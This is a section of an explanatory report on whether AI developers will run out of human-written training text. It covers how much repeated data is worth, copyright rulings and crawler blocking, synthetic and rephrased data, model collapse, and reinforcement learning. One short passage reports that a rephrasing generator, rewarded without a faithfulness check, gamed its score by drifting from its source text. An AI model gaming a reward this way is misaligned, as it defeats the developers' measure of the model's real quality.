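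Tramel puts the practical limit at about two passes over the same data, partly on the basis of "practitioner experience". Lowering the forecast's allowance for repetition from threefold to twofold would reduce the effective stock from 300 to 200 trillion tokens and bring the exhaustion date forward by only about six months.

Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, is a partial remedy. With it, mixture-of-experts models outperformed dense ones even after 64 passes over the same data, although no method matched fresh text. The routers' assignment of tokens to experts stabilised early in training, which is consistent with Tramel's explanation, but Jha and colleagues suspect that the main problem is what the experts memorise. Their largest model had 8.5 billion parameters in total, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

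### Access to text that already exists

Developers may also lose access to text that is already online. A 2024 audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, found that websites had put about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, fully off limits to crawlers. The share was 28% among the most actively maintained and important sources. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Developers keep the copies they already hold, so blocking mainly affects new text.

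Epoch AI argued in 2024 that copyright restrictions would reduce the quality of training data more than its quantity. The audit and Tramel's rough estimates of supply are both consistent with this. Tramel estimates that 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens of text are available under licence from news, book and academic publishers, compared with about 15 trillion from filtered web pages. Losing all the publishers' text would barely change the token count but would remove much of the most carefully edited writing.

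Some owners sell access, as the New York Times did in May 2025 when it agreed to license articles to Amazon. Anthropic instead bought printed books and scanned them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that this scanning was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) explains that the judge considered training separately from the pirated copies Anthropic kept in a central library. He found that the training was fair use but that keeping the pirated library was not.

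Anthropic settled the remaining claims for $1.5 billion, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026). The sum is about a fifth of what Depue estimates the whole industry spends on data each year. However, the settlement compensates authors for piracy and does not set a price for training on books that a developer has bought.

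More recently, on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, a defunct AI start-up. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had used material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to develop a competing search tool. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains that the tool gave lawyers relevant passages from court opinions and did not write new text.

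Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Mills reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the court's reasoning threatens developers of generative models too. But the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, and lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning soon. Mills also reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it had circumvented technical protections. If such claims succeed, developers could be liable for bypassing a website's barriers even where the training itself is lawful.

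Epoch AI's argument assumes that restrictions will affect only particular publishers and collections. It would fail if courts required a licence for all copyrighted text, because copyright automatically covers most writing on the web, including forum posts and personal pages whose authors would be hard to find. US courts had not settled the question by 5 November 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

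## Can repeated and synthetic data replace fresh human text?

Developers who run short of fresh text can use extra computation to train on their existing text several times, rewrite it with a model, or generate new material. In 2024, Epoch AI expected synthetic data, which AI models produce, to help overcome a shortage, though it considered the evidence mixed. Depue, by contrast, expects developers to depend on newly bought data. If another pass or a rewritten page is nearly as useful as a new page, a shortage of text only makes training more expensive. If it is much less useful, extra computation soon improves the model little.

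### What a repeated token is worth

The usual rule of thumb is that training on the same text about four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text. It comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters on as many as 900 billion tokens. One of the largest models, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a final loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion. That run took about 9e21 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra, and most later experiments have been even smaller.

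Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text can replace:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−r/15))

Training for four passes over a dataset is worth as much as training for one pass over fresh text 3.7 times the dataset's size. For ten passes the figure is 7.8 times, and it can't exceed 16 however often the data is repeated.

Too much repetition can make a model worse, which this formula doesn't account for. The model eventually overfits, meaning that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters for 100 passes over 75 million tokens. It did best at pass 16 and got worse after that. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for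 Data Constrained Training*, found that each additional pass does more damage than the one before.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes. For each one, they worked out how much fresh text a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss in a single pass. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to one half after about

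2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

passes, where the tokens include the repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter, 20^0.24 is 2.05, so the formula gives 5.5 passes. The values that Chai and Xiong measured up to that ratio were slightly lower, at four to five.

At 5.5 passes, the 4.5 repeats are worth half as much as the same amount of fresh text, so the run is worth about 3.3 passes of fresh text. The 2023 formula gives 4.9. The newer result is close to the 2024 stock estimate, in which repetition roughly triples the effective stock, but it conflicts with the assumption in Epoch AI's scaling report that five passes are worth as much as five times the text.

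Larger models overfit sooner on the same amount of text. With 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes through the data fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about four for a 2-billion-parameter model. When Chai and Xiong instead gave every model 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, the best number stayed close to four for web text and three for code.

That ratio is close to what a developer might face in 2030. A compute-optimal run of 2e29 FLOP would train a model with 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. If filtering leaves 100 trillion distinct tokens, the developer would have 2.4 per parameter and would need about eight passes over them. In the experiment, models did worse after eight passes than after four, although even 12 passes over web text were better than one. But the largest model had 1.2 billion parameters, and Chai and Xiong did not use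 the standard methods of preventing overfitting.

### Getting more from a fixed dataset

One of those methods is weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step and so makes memorisation harder. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens of text and unlimited computation. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Performance kept improving with model size when they used up to 30 times the usual weight decay.

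They gained more from ensembling, which means training several models independently and averaging their predictions. Together, three 300-million-parameter models achieved a lower loss than the researchers projected for a single model of any size. They estimated that combining both techniques with unlimited computation could match the standard method using 5.17 times less data. They also trained a single model to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the benefit at an eighth of the size, so most of the gain doesn't require running all eight models.

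Later experiments confirm that better training methods help, though the size of the gain varies:

- Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, adjusted weight decay and learning rate to each model's size and number of passes. With ensembling as well, they reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 14% compared with an earlier method on 100 million tokens.
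- Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second training objective in which the model sees text with some tokens hidden. On top of strong weight decay, this was worth about 1.3 times as much distinct text.
- Chen and colleagues replaced some tokens at random, reversed some passages and sometimes had the model predict a token further ahead. The lowest loss fell from 4.015 to 3.805. Their weight decay was weak, so stronger decay might have achieved part of this gain by itself.

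At the growth rates in the 2024 forecast, a fivefold reduction in the data needed would postpone the full use of human text by about two years. But the largest reductions require far more computation. A compute-optimal single pass over 100 million tokens takes about 3e15 FLOP, while Baron and colleagues used up to 1e20 FLOP, about 33,000 times more. A compute-optimal single pass over 100 trillion tokens would take 3e27 FLOP, and a run of 2e29 FLOP is only 67 times larger. Developers in 2030 would therefore probably get only part of the gain.

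The same comparison makes ordinary repetition look more promising. When Baron and colleagues reproduced the earlier method, the loss kept improving until 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP, or 300 to 3,000 times the compute of the single pass. If that ratio holds for much larger models, eight passes with ordinary weight decay would still be useful in 2030.

### What it costs to generate new text

A model's output can be better training data than its average quality suggests, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Suppose a model writes a correct program in one attempt out of twenty. If a developer runs every attempt against reliable tests and keeps only those that pass, the dataset will contain only correct programs. A model can also produce better answers by reasoning in several steps, which takes more computation per answer.

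Epoch AI used the second method to estimate how much computation a fully synthetic dataset would require. If a generator has N parameters and a new model will use ten times as much training computation, the Chinchilla rule gives the new model √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters. Training it on D tokens takes 6 × 3.2 × N × D, or about 19ND, floating-point operations. The generator normally needs 2ND operations to write D tokens. Epoch AI assumed that reasoning step by step multiplies this by ten and raises the quality of the output to that of a model trained with ten times as much computation. Generation then takes 20ND operations, so the total is about twice the computation needed for training alone.

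If training computation grows fivefold a year, doubling the computation required causes a delay of only about five months. But the estimate assumes that the developer keeps every generated token. If only one in five is good enough, generation requires 100ND of computation, and the total is more than six times the computation used for training. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that no one had yet shown that this method works for pretraining a frontier model.

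### Rewriting existing text

Rephrasing takes much less compute. A small model rewrites an existing page in a different style or as questions and answers, so it does not have to supply the facts itself. In Tramel's example, a generator with 12 billion parameters writes 1.9 trillion tokens using about 4.6e22 FLOP. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 6.3 trillion tokens, including the rewritten ones, takes 3.0e23 FLOP, so generation uses about 15% as much compute as training. For a model with 41 trillion parameters, writing a token with the same generator would take only about a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to train on it.

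Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of rephrasing in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text. With larger datasets, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone, and the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

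Generators with 8 billion parameters produced better text than those with 3 billion, but those with 70 billion did no better than those with 8 billion. This supports the low cost estimate, although Kang and colleagues compared the generators using a model with only 1 billion parameters. Their web text was also unfiltered, so some of the speed-up may come from cleaning up messy pages, and developers who already filter carefully might gain less. If 30% is also the best share of synthetic text for frontier models, most of the dataset would still have to be human text.

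In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) tested rewriting when text was scarce. They gave each model a tenth of the text that compute-optimal training requires, close to the 12% available in the 2030 example above. Their system, SynPro, uses a small generator to rephrase and reformat the text. Whenever the main model stops improving, SynPro retrains the generator to focus on what the model has not yet learned. The table shows how much fresh text a model would have needed in a single pass to reach the same average score on nine benchmarks.

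| Model size | Distinct text | Worth with repetition alone | Worth with SynPro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion tokens | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2× |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion tokens | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7× |
| 2 billion | 4 billion tokens | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4× |

The two larger models did better on average than models trained on the same number of fresh tokens. The whole generation process took 27% of the total computing time for the smallest model and 19% for the middle one.

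These averages probably overstate the benefit of rewriting, because most of the benchmarks test knowledge or common sense through questions, and SynPro turns much of the text into questions and answers. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the right ending for a passage, SynPro did worse than fresh text at all three sizes. The generator had also learned from other data before the experiment, so it might have passed on outside knowledge. To test this, Yu and Xiong built a generator from the 400-million-parameter model itself and still achieved a 4.8× gain, though they kept using other models to score the rewrites.

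A more extreme approach is to train on synthetic text alone. *It's All Training* (2026) used 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other pages to generate almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this material scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents with the same amount of computation, but it was weak on tests of broad web knowledge. The models that generated the text had also learned from the output of a frontier model. This limits what the result means for data scarcity, because a small model can learn efficiently from a stronger one, while the developer of the strongest model has no better model to use.

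### Model collapse

Training on generated text also risks model collapse. A model produces rare facts and unusual phrasings less often than they occur in its training data. A successor trained only on that output produces them even less often, and after several generations the text becomes uniform. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Tramel explains that the collapse happened when each generation's output replaced the previous data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that mixing synthetic data with the original real data prevented it.

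*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contains a proof for a simple case in which the data follow a bell curve. After T generations of complete replacement, the expected distance from the true distribution is at least

1 − exp(−T²d / 128πn)

Here d measures the complexity of the data and n is the sample size. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and approaches 1 as the distributions stop overlapping. Larger samples only delay the collapse, with four times as much data allowing twice as many generations before it occurs. Keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. Developers can easily do this because they still have the text they collected before AI output became common on the web.

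Other theoretical work is more pessimistic. According to the overview *Context Collapse* (2026), one proof shows that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. Kang and colleagues found no such effect with rephrased text, even though it made up a third of their best mixture. They point out that the theory concerns highly simplified models and that the accompanying language experiment used a 124-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories. But their own results were closer to the theory's predictions when a generator wrote textbook-style passages from keywords. Their experiments also covered only one generation of training on synthetic data, so they cannot rule out damage that builds up over several.

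The difference between the two kinds of text suggests that staying close to human sources matters. Yu and Xiong clustered documents by meaning and found that 99.2% of SynPro's rephrasings stayed in the same cluster as the original, compared with 42.2% for the same generator without their training. SynPro's text was still slightly more predictable than human writing, so some variety was lost.

### Reinforcement learning

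In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own scored attempts, so a developer can produce more training data by using more computation, without needing existing text to rewrite. DeepMind used about 100 times as much computation to simulate games for its Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero as it did to train the model, according to Epoch AI. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, matched or surpassed human experts using only games it had played against itself.

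In Go, the rules determine exactly who has won. Checking a mathematical answer or testing a computer program is almost as reliable, although a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Scoring an essay or a business plan requires a person or another model, and both make mistakes.

Such mistakes matter most on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, more than four fifths of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right only 1% of the time, about five in six of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts do not help, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. This is one reason Epoch AI expects the quality of synthetic data to level off when checking is imperfect, however much computation a developer uses.

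A generator can also learn to raise its training score without improving its text if the score measures the wrong thing. When Yu and Xiong rewarded their generator without checking whether its text was faithful to the source, the similarity between its rephrasings and the source fell from 0.68 before training to 0.52 after, on a scale with a maximum of 1. With a reward for faithfulness, the similarity rose to 0.75.

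It is less clear how far reinforcement learning can take a language model beyond its pretraining data. Tramel cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies patterns the model has already learned, and concludes that pretraining limits what it can achieve. This is not true of reinforcement learning in general, since AlphaZero started without any human games, but pretraining does make a large difference for language models. In one experiment Tramel describes, researchers pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, 20% of them from reasoning examples. After reinforcement learning, it scored 32% on a programming benchmark, compared with 13% for a model pretrained without those examples.

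Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce the need for new human text most in mathematics and programming, if developers can find enough hard problems, though Depue doubts they can.
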